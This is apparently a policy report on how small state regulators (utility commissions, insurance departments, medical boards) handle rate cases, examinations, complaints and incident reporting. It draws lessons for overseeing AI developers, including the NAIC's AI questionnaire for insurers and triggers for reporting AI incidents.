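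The gap between allowed returns and the cost of capital depends on how one estimates that cost. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, a 2025 working paper, puts allowed returns 2 to 5 percentage points above the cost of capital over most of the past three decades in its main estimate. Assumptions closer to those of state commissions reduce the gap to between half a point and two points, and the yearly cost ranges from $3 billion to $11 billion. Utilities can fairly reply that they have to raise huge sums and that a return set too low would deter investors. But British regulators have allowed returns up to 4 points lower, and British utilities still attract investment.

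Timing explains part of the gap. Utilities wait longer to start a new case when the allowed return is generous than when it is poor. Commissions can start a case themselves, and they can see more of a utility's records than advocates can. But without a utility's filing to examine, their staff have to build the case for a cut from scratch, which is slow and expensive.

The hearing may also miss a larger error in the allowed return. Utilities asked for about a percentage point more than they got, so opponents and staff did push them down. But commissions also look at what other commissions have recently allowed, and if those returns are too high, the parties may argue over half a point when the error is two or three points. A small staff could do more about this with a formula that adjusts the return automatically with interest rates than with another expert witness. Vermont has used such a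 rule.

### Settlements and secret contracts

Settlements save a small staff months of work, but they cut short the testing of evidence. In Rode and Fischbeck's data, utilities' returns exceeded government bond yields by an average of 6.29 percentage points in settled cases and 4.64 in fully litigated ones. After they allow for other factors, the difference between the two groups is less than a tenth of a point. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found a difference of about 0.3 points. Even that doesn't prove that settling raises returns, because a utility with a weak case may be more willing to settle, or may give up something else in exchange for a better return.

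Special contracts are a more serious weakness. A very large customer, such as a data center, can negotiate its own price with the utility instead of paying the published price for its customer class. If serving the data center costs $100 million a year and the contract brings in $80 million, the utility can try to recover the remaining $20 million from its other customers in its next rate case.

*Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) reviewed 40 commission proceedings on special contracts with data centers. Commissions often approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. Few if any outside parties took part, and commissions routinely granted the utility's request to keep the terms secret. Other customers had little reason to object, since any harm would reach them only later and indirectly. Commission staff and the state advocate sometimes objected but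 often lacked the time to work through the utility's figures. Mississippi has taken away its commission's power to review contracts between utilities and data centers.

Martin and Peskoe could not measure how much cost utilities had shifted to other customers, because the contracts are secret. Their best evidence that utilities shift costs this way comes from an older dispute. Duke Energy gave a large customer a $325 million discount to stop it from switching to a cheaper supplier, and internal documents described a plan to shift the cost to other customers. The commission's own process had not produced those documents, which came out only because the rival supplier sued Duke under antitrust law.

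Utilities reply that these contracts cover the full cost of serving the data center. They also argue that a big new customer helps pay for wires and power plants that everyone uses, which can lower other people's bills. That can happen, and Martin and Peskoe accept that a data center could in theory pay too much. But a commission with only the utility's calculation cannot tell whether the data center is paying too much or too little.

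Some commissions have since moved data centers onto published terms that other parties can contest. AEP Ohio proposed that data centers commit for ten years to pay for most of the capacity they request, whether or not they use it. The big technology companies opposed the plan, while the state's consumer advocate supported a revised version. In July 2025 the Ohio commission approved terms that make large new data centers pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. That November, Virginia's commission created a separate class for very large customers, also with long contracts and minimum payments. These rules protect other customers from paying for power lines to data centers that never open, but they don't settle whether the price is high enough.

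### Who could oppose an AI developer

A state AI office has nobody in the advocate's role. Other developers would understand a rival's safety tests best, but they may share its interest in light rules, and they would also want its documents for competitive reasons. Companies that buy AI models are more like a utility's industrial customers. A bank or hospital group has the money to hire experts and an interest in whether a model is reliable, but much less interest in harm to people who never use the model. Nonprofits and university researchers care about that harm, but they have little money and no right to the documents.

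A publicly funded advocate with legal access to a developer's test results and incident records is probably the best fit for AI oversight. A utility advocate's office can do useful work with ten or fifteen people, but it can draw on decades of earlier decisions and an accounting system that everyone understands, and an AI advocate would have neither. An AI advocate would also need strict confidentiality rules, since a report on how a model helped with a cyberattack could be dangerous to publish.

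The harder problem is getting a case started. A utility opens its books because it wants approval to raise its rates, but an AI developer needs no licence, so it has nothing to apply for. An AI office would have to open a proceeding itself, perhaps after a critical safety incident (an event involving a frontier model that the developer must report by law) or when it doubts that a developer is following its own safety framework. It would need the legal power to open the case and to compel documents. A year-long hearing would still be too slow to decide whether a new model should go on sale, but it would better suit less urgent questions, such as whether a company's testing methods are sound or what went wrong in an incident.

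## Examinations: choosing whom to inspect and what to look at

An insurance department can send examiners into any insurer it licenses on its own initiative, and the insurer must open its books and usually pay for the examination. But examiners are scarce. If the roughly 600 financial examiners in state departments examined every domestic insurer once in five years, each examination would get roughly 900 hours, or about half of one examiner's working year. Contractors add to that time, and examiners often cover sister companies together. Even so, a department has to choose which insurers to examine first and which parts of their business to check.

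### From quarterly accounts to a ranking

Insurers file financial statements every quarter and a much fuller one each year, all on standard forms. Software calculates a set of ratios from these statements and flags unusual results. One ratio divides a property insurer's premiums, minus what it paid for reinsurance, by its *surplus* (assets minus liabilities). The software flags a result above 300% because the company may be selling more insurance than it can safely support. An analyst then looks for an explanation, which may be harmless, such as a merger.

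Another formula, which has legal consequences, calculates how much capital an insurer needs for the risks it has taken. If the insurer's capital falls below twice that benchmark, it must submit a recovery plan. Below one and a half times the benchmark, the department must examine it. The department may take control of the insurer if its capital falls below the benchmark, and must do so if it falls below 70% of the benchmark. These triggers help a small staff because a struggling insurer cannot easily persuade the department to wait.

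The ratios are only as accurate as the company's own estimates. Suppose an insurer collects $250 million in premiums and reports a surplus of $100 million, which gives a comfortable ratio of 250%. It has set aside $400 million for open claims but will need $480 million, so its true surplus is $20 million and its true ratio is 1,250%. Later statements will show the shortfall as the claims come due, but by then the insurer may have sold two more years of underpriced policies.

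Analysts therefore also consider credit ratings, changes of management, auditors' warnings and complaints before ranking the insurers. A troubled company may have to report monthly and is likely to be examined early, while a stable one gets a routine review of its accounts and the periodic examination that the law requires.

### Inside a risk-focused examination

Examiners used to spend much of their time confirming that a balance sheet was correct on a particular date. The NAIC's handbook for financial examiners now has them start with what could go wrong at the company, in seven phases:

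1. The team reads the accounts, earlier examinations and the outside auditor's papers, interviews senior managers, and picks the most important activities.
2. It lists the main risks in each activity and rates them as if the company had no safeguards. This is the *inherent risk*.
3. It identifies the company's safeguards and tests whether they work.
4. It rates the risk that remains, called the *residual risk*.
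5. It does its detailed checking where the residual risk is high.
6. It updates the company's ranking and the plan for supervising it.
7. It writes a public report and, if necessary, a private letter to management.

If a home insurer has grown quickly, the examiners would probably see a high risk that it has set aside too little for claims. The company might say that a senior adjuster reviews every large claim. The examiners pull some files and find that she usually signed them after the company had paid. They no longer trust that safeguard, so an actuary recalculates the reserves from the claims data. If the reviews had been genuine, the examiners could have done a smaller check.

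The team usually has an examiner in charge, several other examiners, an actuary and a computer systems specialist. Its size and hours vary widely with the company. The method saves the most time when the company's safeguards are good, which makes the third phase critical. A team that simply accepts the company's description of its safeguards will skip the detailed work that could have proved the description wrong.

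### One examination for many states

If Washington examined every insurer in its market once every five years, it would need 295 examinations a year. It needs only seven or eight because it leaves home states to examine out-of-state insurers.

States can rely on one another like this because the NAIC accredits departments that meet its standards for laws, staff and procedures. Other states accept an accredited department's examinations. When a group owns insurers in several states, the departments choose a lead state to plan the examination, divide up the tasks and share the results, so that the group's investment office does not have to answer the same questions from each state.

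The risk of this saving is that if the home state misses something, dozens of other departments may miss it too. They can still send their own examiners, but they have little reason to until they suspect a problem.

### AIG's lent bonds

The life insurers owned by American International Group (AIG) lent bonds to banks and took cash as security. A company that does this normally keeps the cash in safe, short-term investments, because the bank can return the bonds and ask for its money back at short notice. An AIG affiliate pooled the cash from insurers in several states and put most of it into mortgage-backed securities, which were hard to sell quickly once the housing market fell.

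The usual warning signs were weak. Most of the securities had top credit ratings, so the capital formula treated them as nearly safe. The statement forms of the time also required little detail about how insurers invested this kind of cash. By the end of June 2008, AIG's accounts showed about $75 billion owed to the borrowers and investments worth about $60 billion.

In September the borrowers rushed to get their cash back. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had to provide up to $37.8 billion in October, and in December it lent $19.5 billion to a company it had set up to buy the mortgage securities.

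State regulators found the problem before the collapse. Eric Dinallo, then New York's insurance superintendent, told Congress in March 2009 that they had been working with AIG to shrink the program. A slow wind-down might have succeeded if losses in AIG's derivatives business had not frightened the borrowers. But the regulators had found the risk too late to remove it cheaply, because the $15 billion gap already existed in June and AIG could not close the program quickly without selling at a loss. The NAIC later required insurers to list the investments they buy with cash from such programs, so an analyst can now see them without waiting for an examination.

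### Market conduct examinations

An insurer with plenty of capital can still cheat its customers. Market conduct examiners look for this, but at the end of 2020 there was only one examiner for about every 29 domestic insurers. Most departments therefore do not examine every company's conduct on a fixed schedule. They look for companies with more complaints than their market share would suggest, and for odd figures in the yearly data insurers submit on claims, cancellations and lawsuits.

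A department usually starts with a letter or a request for data. If the answers are poor, examiners pull a sample of files on the practice that worries them, such as late claim payments. The NAIC's handbook uses a benchmark error rate of 7% for claims and 10% for most other practices, so examiners do not treat every mistake as misconduct.

Outside records can reveal more than a company's files. After 2009, several states found that life insurers had used a federal list of deaths to stop annuity payments to dead customers, but that some had not used the same list to find families who were owed life insurance money. Examiners could discover this without understanding a complicated model, because they had a second list and the authority to compare it with the company's own. In 2012, MetLife agreed to pay the states $40 million and to search for unpaid benefits.

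### When breaking the rule pays

Examiners will never check most files, so much of their effect depends on what companies do when nobody is looking. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in 1968. A company that cares only about money will comply if

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a car insurer settles 400,000 claims between examinations and underpays 5% of them by $200 each, gaining $4 million. A sample of 100 files would contain about five underpaid claims, which is below the 7% benchmark, so an examiner could see the errors and attribute them to carelessness. If the department had a 20% chance of recognizing the scheme and punishing it, the penalty would have to be at least $20 million to offset the gain.

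Many states cap fines. The NAIC's model law on claims practices limits the total to $100,000, or $250,000 for flagrant violations, though each state sets its own figures. The table shows the effect of the higher cap, with and without a requirement that the insurer repay its customers.

| | 20% chance of detection | 40% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fine needed to deter | $20 million | $10 million |
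| Fine needed if the insurer must also repay $4 million | $16 million | $6 million |
| Expected cost of a $250,000 fine | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected cost of a $250,000 fine plus repayment | $850,000 | $1.7 million |

Doubling the chance of detection would halve the fine needed to deter the insurer if fines were uncapped, but under the cap it adds only $50,000 to the expected fine for a scheme worth $4 million. Requiring repayment deters more, but even then the department would have to catch the insurer 94% of the time before the scheme stopped being worthwhile.

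Real companies have reasons besides fines to comply. Many managers would obey the rule anyway, and others fear lawsuits, bad publicity or the loss of a licence. Several states can also act together, as they did against MetLife, so that the company faces many penalties at once. But where fines are capped, as in state AI laws, hiring more examiners will do little to deter a large and profitable violation unless the regulator can threaten something else.

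### A questionnaire for insurers' AI

Examiners now also have to decide which of an insurer's AI systems to look at. In 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin that tells insurers to govern their use of AI and manage its risks. A working group then wrote a questionnaire, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, to help examiners find out whether insurers do so. The group later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. Each state can decide whether to use the supplement, which is neither a certification nor a law. It has four exhibits.

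| Exhibit | What it asks the insurer |
|---|---|
| A | How many AI systems it uses in each part of the business, and how many models directly affect consumers or have a material financial impact |
| B | Who is responsible for AI, what the board hears about it, who tests the models and how the company oversees vendors |
| C | For each high-risk model, its type and developer, its known risks, how and when the company last tested it, and any action regulators have taken over it |
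| D | Which of about two dozen kinds of data its AI uses, from aerial images to voice analysis, and where the data come from |

A regulator can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the company uses little AI or uses it only for low-risk tasks. Exhibit A thus screens AI systems much as the financial ratios screen companies. Mondaq's guide for insurers, *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, describes the pilot as partly a "de facto early exam-style inquiry" that could affect which companies regulators target.

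### What insurers objected to

Trade groups criticized the project heavily, Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. In the comments collected in the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), companies said that the questions were too broad and overlapped with existing examinations. Several commenters wanted to exclude generalized linear models, which insurers have used for years to set prices. The life insurers' trade association wanted to remove the questions about financial risk. It also objected to counting AI with only "indirect" effects, because that would cover the AI built into ordinary office products.

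Exhibit D was especially unpopular, and the life insurers wanted to delete it. One company said it might not be able to supply the details for a system it licensed from a vendor. Those details are even harder to get for general-purpose AI models, since a company that buys one often cannot find out what data went into it. The complaint is fair as far as the paperwork goes, but if an insurer cannot say what data its vendor's system uses, an examiner has good reason to ask how the insurer knows the system is lawful.

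The regulators conceded some points by dropping indirect effects and limiting several questions in Exhibit B to "material" AI systems. They kept Exhibit D and the generalized linear models, but gave those models a separate count in the later draft so that an examiner can set them aside.

### The pilot and what examiners learned

Twelve states, including California, Florida and Connecticut, tried out the questionnaire from March to September 2026. New York and Texas did not take part. The law firm Bressler (2026) reported that most of the states expected to contact between one and ten companies each. Even if all twelve contacted ten, they would reach only 120 companies, or about 2% of the country's domestic insurers. Some states added the questions to examinations they had already planned, while others sent them separately. According to the NAIC (2026), some had not sent the questions by mid-year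 because they were waiting for scheduled examinations to begin.

The published lessons are mostly about the questionnaire. Companies and regulators needed a clearer distinction between an AI system and the models inside it, because the counts in Exhibit A meant little without one. Some requests for documents that examiners wanted were also only implicit in earlier drafts. The NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a summary of the changes, lists an explicit request for an inventory of the company's models as the most important addition. The new draft also requests the name and page number of the document supporting each answer on the governance checklist, so that an examiner can look it up. Other new questions cover how the company makes its models explainable and whether it cut staff when it introduced an AI system.

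The working group planned to revise the draft twice more and consider adopting it at the NAIC's autumn meeting. It scheduled public discussions for 8 October and 2 November, and a session at the meeting for 16 November. The group's page, the NAIC's *2026 Charges*, lists the session but no vote, so adoption is unconfirmed.

### Checking the answers

The questionnaire relies on self-reporting. In Exhibit C, the company also decides which models count as high-risk, so an insurer that rates its claims model as low-risk can leave it out. The NAIC's August draft (2026) reduces this problem by having companies report a model's risk before safeguards are taken into account. It also lets a company propose its own threshold for what is material if it explains the choice.

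An examiner can avoid relying on the company's ratings by choosing models herself from the full inventory. She can compare the inventory with the company's rate filings and its payments to vendors, which might reveal a system the company forgot to list. For a claims model, she can pull a sample of denied claims and see what the human reviewer did. If the reviewer accepted 998 of the model's 1,000 recommendations, often within seconds, the review is probably a formality.

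Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, gave the working group similar advice in August. The answer he heard most consistently about AI governance was that a human was "in the loop", but he had seen little documentation. He suggested asking for a case in which a person had changed the result or stopped the process, and asking what the company did when its monitoring found a problem. For AI agents, which can take actions such as paying a claim, he wanted evidence that the company had tested the agents' permissions and could stop them and undo their actions.

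These checks require staff who know what to ask for and access to records. The draft tells regulators to cite their examination powers when they send the questions, which makes it harder for a company to refuse. Testing a model directly takes more skill. An examiner might submit pairs of made-up claims that differ only in the customer's postcode. Many departments would need an outside specialist to design the test and interpret the results.

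Timing is also a problem because an AI system can change between examinations even if its model does not. Imsirovic described tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave AI models ten times as much computing power to work through simulated cyberattacks. Their performance improved by 59% without any retraining. An insurer could therefore report the same model two years in a row even though its system had become much more capable, and examinations every five years would be far too infrequent to catch the change.

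Connecticut, one of the pilot states, has since proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026). The proposal would also require insurers to have a way to halt unauthorized actions by their AI. If insurers run the tests themselves, examiners will have to repeat some of them to know whether the insurers reported the results honestly.

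## Complaints and incident reports: how medical boards learn of harm

Insurance departments examine each insurer every few years, but a medical board has too many doctors to do the same. California had 155,303 licensed doctors in mid-2025. The state's Health Quality Investigation Unit, which investigates the more serious complaints, has about 86 investigator posts, judging by figures in its *Update to the Medical Board of California* (2026). Even with every post filled, investigators who did nothing but visit one doctor a day would need about eight years to see everyone. They would also learn little, because a visitor can't tell whether last month's operation was necessary. So medical boards mostly wait for someone to report harm.

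### A complaint's path through California's board

Suppose a patient complains that a surgeon damaged her bowel and then ignored her fever. An analyst opens a file, within eight days on average, and asks her to sign a release for her medical records. The analyst requests the records and the surgeon's account of the treatment. A consultant, normally a doctor in the same specialty, reads the file and decides whether the complaint needs a full investigation.

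The consultant compares the surgeon's work with what a reasonable doctor in that specialty would have done. According to Alexan RPM's *Enforcement Monitor Final Report* (2023), a legislature-ordered review of the board, a doctor's care violates California's medical practice act only if it includes an extreme lapse or at least two ordinary ones. The damaged bowel might count as one lapse and the ignored fever as another. If the surgeon had treated the fever promptly, the board would probably have closed the complaint, even though the patient was badly hurt.

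If the case goes forward, an investigator interviews the people involved and gets an outside expert's opinion. A lawyer in the attorney general's office decides whether the evidence supports a formal charge, called an accusation. The surgeon can then settle or go to a hearing before an administrative law judge, and a panel of board members makes the final decision.

The table uses figures from the Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). It counts what happened at each stage that year, so most of the accusations stem from complaints made in earlier years.

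| Stage | Cases | Share of complaints received | Average time at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint received | 9,707 | 100% | 155 days |
| Sent for investigation | 1,012 | 10.4% | 330 days with civilian staff, 542 with sworn investigators |
| Sent to the attorney general | 445 | 4.6% | 94 days to file charges |
| Accusation filed | 239 | 2.5% | 400 days to a final outcome |
| Licence revoked or surrendered | 84 | 0.9% | |

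Another 116 doctors went on probation and 97 received a public reprimand. These counts leave out doctors who were already on probation and broke its terms.

A board that sends only a tenth of complaints to an investigator may still be handling the rest properly. The complaint unit closed 7,584 complaints that year, including 1,586 that were outside the board's authority and 644 duplicates. *Board Enforcement Data* (2025), the Medical Board of California's reply to critics, points out that the board has to close a complaint when it lacks grounds to act. But 40% of the closures were for insufficient evidence (1,601) or because the complainant did not respond (1,439), and those numbers depend partly on how hard the staff try to gather evidence and reach complainants.

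Patient advocates at Consumer Watchdog said in 2023 that the board closed most complaints about deaths and serious injuries without speaking to the patient or family. A new unit began offering interviews in January 2025, and many complainants were willing to talk. By the end of June 2026, the unit had invited 2,051 people and interviewed 1,331 of them.

Cases that reached a decision took an average of 3.1 years in fiscal 2025–26, according to the Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026). The doctor can usually keep practising in the meantime. The board can seek an emergency suspension, but it obtained only 30 interim suspension orders in 2024–25.

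Some of the delay comes from finding experts. Alexan RPM's *Enforcement Monitor Initial Report* (2023) found that the board paid them $150 or $200 an hour, while some specialists it approached said the market rate was $800. More delay comes from passing cases between agencies. From 2006 to 2018, investigators and prosecutors worked on cases together. Since then, prosecutors have not seen a case until the investigation is finished, and Alexan found that they now reject more cases or send them back for more evidence.

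### Checking the complaints a board closes

A wrongly closed complaint is hard to find later. Alexan asked for the files on 37 of the 2,362 complaints about negligence causing serious injury or death that the board had closed without a field investigation over six years. Only 19 were available, because staff had purged the rest under rules that let them destroy some files after a year. Staff had followed the required steps in all 19 cases, which is mildly reassuring about procedure, but Alexan did not check whether the consultants' medical opinions were right.

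North Carolina's medical board refused to give the state's auditors its investigation records, citing a confidentiality law, according to WHQR's *Audit says public can't be sure N.C. Medical Board properly oversees physician* (2023). The auditors argued that the law made an exception for them, but they could test only investigations that had led to public action. They could not properly check the cases in which the board had decided to do nothing. Of the 85 investigations they tested, 25 had missed the state's six-month limit, Carolina Journal reported.

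### Why Arizona's complaints take so long

State auditors expect the Arizona Medical Board to resolve complaints within 180 days. The Arizona Auditor General's *A Performance Audit and Sunset Review of the Arizona Medical Board* (2026) reports that 487 of the 625 complaints the board closed in fiscal 2024 (78%) took longer, and the slowest took about four and a half years. Five earlier audits, beginning in 1981, had also found delays. The 2017 audit found that about a quarter of the previous year's complaints had taken too long, so the board has become slower since then.

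The board's directors blamed a shortage of staff, and about ten of its 63.5 positions were indeed empty in February 2026. But when the auditors went through 20 complaints in detail, they found long waits that had little to do with investigators' workload:

- In six cases, staff took an average of 76 days to send the doctor a first request for information.
- In six cases with subpoenas, the records took an average of 118 days to arrive. The board never asked a court to enforce a subpoena.
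- In six cases, it took about 82 days to find an outside doctor willing to review the file. Staff approached one doctor at a time and waited for an answer, to keep on good terms with them.
- In seven cases, staff took an average of 83 days to send a closing letter after the director had already dismissed or closed the complaint.

These samples are tiny, but setting a deadline for each step would require almost no resources. The auditors also estimated that moving 15 other employees to investigations would let the board close 705 more complaints a year, or 47 per employee. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes they would work as fast as experienced investigators and the board could find enough medical experts for the extra cases. By March 2026 the board had set a 252-day limit for investigations, but this is longer than the auditors' limit for resolving the whole complaint.

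One of the delayed cases involved a doctor accused of performing an unnecessary procedure without the patient's consent. The board received three more complaints about the same doctor while it investigated. The board took more than three years to reprimand the doctor and restrict their practice.

### Reports that the law requires

In 2024–25 the public made 6,265 of California's 9,707 complaints, while other doctors and professional societies made 109. Patients know when they have been hurt, but a nurse or another surgeon is much more likely to recognize bad technique. States therefore require hospitals, insurers and others to report certain events.

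California's board received 446 reports of malpractice payments that year, 127 of hospitals disciplining doctors, and two from coroners. The courts, which are supposed to report malpractice judgments, sent none for the second year running. Few malpractice suits end in a verdict for the patient, but a state with so many doctors very likely had at least one in two years. The board may still have heard about some of these judgments from insurers, which is a good reason to require more than one source to report the same event.

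The federal government also runs the National Practitioner Data Bank, which opened in 1990. It collects reports of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions from across the country so that a doctor cannot escape a bad record by moving. A hospital must report a doctor if it restricts the doctor's *privileges* (permission to treat patients there) for more than 30 days over competence or conduct, or if the doctor resigns during an investigation or to avoid one. Hospitals must check the Data Bank before granting privileges and every two years afterward. Medical boards can use it too, but the public can't look up a doctor by name.

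Before the Data Bank opened, the federal government expected hospitals to send 5,000 reports a year and the health care industry expected 10,000, but the actual number was far lower. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that almost half of the country's hospitals had not reported a single doctor by the end of 2007. *3 loopholes incentivize hospitals to not report physician safety concerns*, in Becker's Hospital Review, later put the share at roughly 45%. In Texas it was two-thirds, according to the television station WFAA.

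A small hospital may go years without having anyone to report. Singh, in *National Practitioner Data Bank*, found that a hospital's size and location partly explain how much it reports. Audits of hospitals' own files provide better evidence of under-reporting. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, identified 104 providers whose care had raised concerns at five veterans' medical facilities between 2020 and 2024. The facilities did not consistently report providers to state boards or the Data Bank when their own policy required it.

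Hospitals have reasons not to report doctors. A doctor who loses privileges may sue, and a public dispute can frighten patients away. If the doctor agrees to leave quietly, the hospital avoids both and can say no formal investigation was under way. The 30-day rule also gives hospitals a reason to suspend doctors for 30 days or less, to avoid reporting them. Malpractice reporting has a similar gap. Lawyers can arrange for the hospital to pay the settlement and the patient to drop the claim against the doctor, which normally leaves nothing to report under the doctor's name.

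The main federal penalty for a hospital that fails to report is a three-year loss of some of its protection against lawsuits over peer review. Suppose a hospital thinks a report has a one-in-four chance of leading to a $400,000 legal fight, an expected cost of $100,000. If it has a 2% chance of being caught staying silent, the penalty would have to cost it more than $5 million to make reporting cheaper.

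### Christopher Duntsch

The neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch began operating at a Baylor hospital in Plano, Texas, in 2011. In February 2012 he operated on a friend and left him paralysed from the neck down. The hospital kept Duntsch from operating for a few weeks, then let him return. In March another patient bled to death after he operated on her. When he resigned in April, the hospital gave him a letter saying it had not restricted his privileges, and it did not report him to the Data Bank.

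That July, Dallas Medical Center gave Duntsch temporary privileges. Within days, one of his patients there had died and another, Mary Efurd, had lost much of the use of her legs. He left that hospital too, and it also seems not to have reported him to the Data Bank at the time. The surgeon who repaired Efurd's spine and at least one other surgeon complained to the Texas Medical Board, but Duntsch was able to keep operating elsewhere.

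The board suspended his licence in June 2013, nearly a year after Efurd's operation. By then he had operated on about 38 people in the Dallas area and injured more than 30 of them. In 2017 a jury convicted him over Efurd's operation and sentenced him to life in prison.

A report from the first hospital could have warned the second, which had no other easy way to learn what had happened in Plano. But a report would not have solved everything, since the Texas board eventually heard from surgeons who knew exactly what was wrong and still took months to act.

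Other hospitals have also let troubled surgeons leave without reporting them. *Hospitals Underreport to NPDB, Creating Doubt* (2022) describes a health system in the Northwest that agreed to pay more than $22 million over allegations that two former spine surgeons had performed unnecessary operations. Staff had raised concerns, and the hospital had spent more than 30 days looking into the surgeons' work.

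### What a low disciplinary rate means

Some states discipline doctors at much higher rates than others. *Variations by state in physician disciplinary actions by US medical licensure boards* (Harris and Byhoff, 2017) used Data Bank records from 2010 to 2014. Boards took 21,647 actions in those years, and in 5,137 of them the doctor lost or gave up a licence, at least temporarily. States' adjusted yearly rates ranged from 2.13 to 7.93 actions per 1,000 doctors. Delaware, Kentucky and Ohio had the highest rates, while Massachusetts, New York, Connecticut and Pennsylvania had some of the lowest, according to Michigan Medicine's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State*.

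Those rates do not show which boards are doing a good job, because three things determine them:

sanctions per 1,000 doctors = serious misconduct per 1,000 doctors × share reported × share of reports that end in a sanction

The three hypothetical states below have the same disciplinary rate.

| | Misconduct per 1,000 doctors | Share reported | Share of reports sanctioned | Sanctions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
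| Good doctors | 8 | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| Weak enforcement | 40 | 50% | 10% | 2 |
| Few reports | 40 | 10% | 50% | 2 |

Public Citizen's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* compares boards by their serious actions per 1,000 doctors. It assumes that doctors are about equally good in every state, so any difference must come from the board. Doctors probably don't vary fourfold in quality between states, so the assumption is a reasonable start. But the ranking cannot distinguish the board in the second row of the table from the one in the third, and those two boards need different remedies.

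Complaint counts are hard to compare across states. California received about 62 complaints per 1,000 doctors in 2024–25, while Arizona opened about 30 per 1,000 licences and permits in fiscal 2024. Much of that gap may come from how the states count, because California's figure includes complaints that turn out to be outside the board's authority. Penalty counts can also mislead. California issued 609 citations in 2025–26, up from 179 the year before, but 569 of them went to doctors who had failed an audit of their continuing education.

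Harris and Byhoff found no significant link between a state's discipline rate and its malpractice climate or supply of doctors, The Hospitalist reported. States with many severe penalties also did not tend to have many mild ones. If bad doctors were the main cause of high discipline rates, both kinds of penalty should probably rise together, so the lack of such a pattern points toward differences in how boards work.

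A second approach is to check whether boards act against doctors whom hospitals have already acted against. Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them* (2011) examined 10,672 doctors whom hospitals had reported to the Data Bank for losing or having limits on their privileges. State boards had taken no action against 55% of them. Some of those doctors may not have deserved any, but a lack of reports can't explain the inaction, because the hospitals had already sent them.

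Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen compared medical boards in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (2010), using data from 1993 to 2003. Boards with more staff disciplined doctors more often, as did boards that were organizationally independent of the rest of state government. Political control over a board's budget made no clear difference, and neither did public oversight, a common remedy for concerns about doctors judging doctors. If staffing affects how many doctors a board disciplines, then low rates elsewhere are at least partly due to a lack of staff, though more discipline isn't always better.

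### What makes reports arrive

State AI laws use the same method when they require developers to report critical safety incidents by a deadline. The medical boards' record suggests that the wording of the trigger matters more than the deadline. Hospitals can avoid reporting when the trigger depends on their own decisions, such as how long to suspend a doctor or whether to call an inquiry an investigation. An insurer has much less room to argue about whether it paid a claim. For an AI developer, "the company cut off a model's access to its systems because of something the model did" would be a better trigger than "the model posed a serious risk", because cutting off access is an event with a date and a log entry. The rule should also cover a company that withdraws a model before it finishes investigating what went wrong, since this is the nearest equivalent of a doctor's quiet resignation.

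A regulator can make reporting less risky for companies by keeping early reports confidential and not punishing a company merely for having had an incident. It also needs a realistic chance of catching companies that say nothing. Employees are the most likely to know, but few will come forward unless the law protects their jobs and lets them go directly to the regulator. An engineer who reports her own employer has more to lose than the surgeons who reported Duntsch, who did not work for him.

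A regulator also needs something to compare the reports with. The National Practitioner Data Bank's *Hospitals* page describes how hospitals attest that they have reported everything they should, but a hospital that hides a case can still sign the attestation. GAO's review of files was a much better check. An AI office could ask a developer's large customers and cloud providers to report serious incidents separately, and follow up whenever one of them describes an event the developer left out. A handful of people could do this, because there are few frontier developers and comparing reports doesn't require knowing how a model works.

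Investigating the reports takes many more people. The Health Quality Investigation Unit closed 894 cases in 2024–25, or roughly ten per post, though many posts were vacant. If an AI incident takes about as much work as a serious medical complaint, three investigators could handle around 30 a year. They would have to decide early which reports to investigate and let the minor ones wait, as California does. An office already at full capacity also can't keep up when reports increase. When complaints to California's board rose by 24% in 2025–26, the number waiting in its complaint unit grew by 72%.

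## Borrowed expertise: shared bodies, contractors and paid auditors

A small agency does not have to employ every specialist it needs. Insurance departments share a central staff, bring in contractors, and accept some judgments from firms that the industry pays. The arrangements in the table differ mainly in who picks and who pays the expert.

| Expert | Picked by | Paid by | Who sees the firm's data |
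|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC staff | The states together | Mostly the industry, through fees | NAIC staff and participating states |
| Florida's hurricane model panel | State officials | A state-run reinsurance fund | The panel's experts, at the modeler's office |
| Contract examiner | The department | The insurer under examination | The examiner and the department |
| Private credit rating firm | The borrower or the investor | The borrower or the investor | Mainly the rating firm |

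### A central staff for fifty departments

The NAIC has no legal power over insurers, but state departments do much of their work on its systems. The NAIC (2024) proposed spending $173.6 million in 2025, about 9% of what the departments had projected they would spend in fiscal 2023. More than half of that goes to staff. Much of the NAIC's revenue comes from fees insurers pay to file their rates and financial data, so the states get help that they would otherwise have to ask their legislatures to fund.

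The savings are largest for rare skills. One of the eight projects the NAIC announced with the budget was to assess collateralized loan obligations, which are bundles of corporate loans that insurers buy as investments. The NAIC requested $561,000 for one more analyst, consultants and software. Fifty departments working separately would need fifty analysts, and most would probably not hire one.

The NAIC's actuaries also review pricing models for states that have signed an agreement with the NAIC. An actuary drafts questions that the state can send to the insurer and writes a technical report. Other participating states can read the report when the insurer files a similar model with them, so one review can serve many departments. But a department with no actuary of its own may struggle to judge the insurer's answers.

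The departments themselves are also reviewed for accreditation every five years. A team of outside reviewers, many of them former regulators, reads a sample of a department's financial analyses and examination files and interviews its staff. A committee of commissioners then votes on accreditation. Losing it would expose a state's own insurers to repeat examinations by other states, and that threat has persuaded legislatures to pass the laws the NAIC's standards require.

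Accreditation is much less useful for telling good departments from mediocre ones. The commissioners who vote know that their own departments will later face a vote by colleagues, and all 50 states are now accredited. The standards also concern financial supervision, so a department can pass without having anyone who understands a pricing model.

### Florida's hurricane model panel

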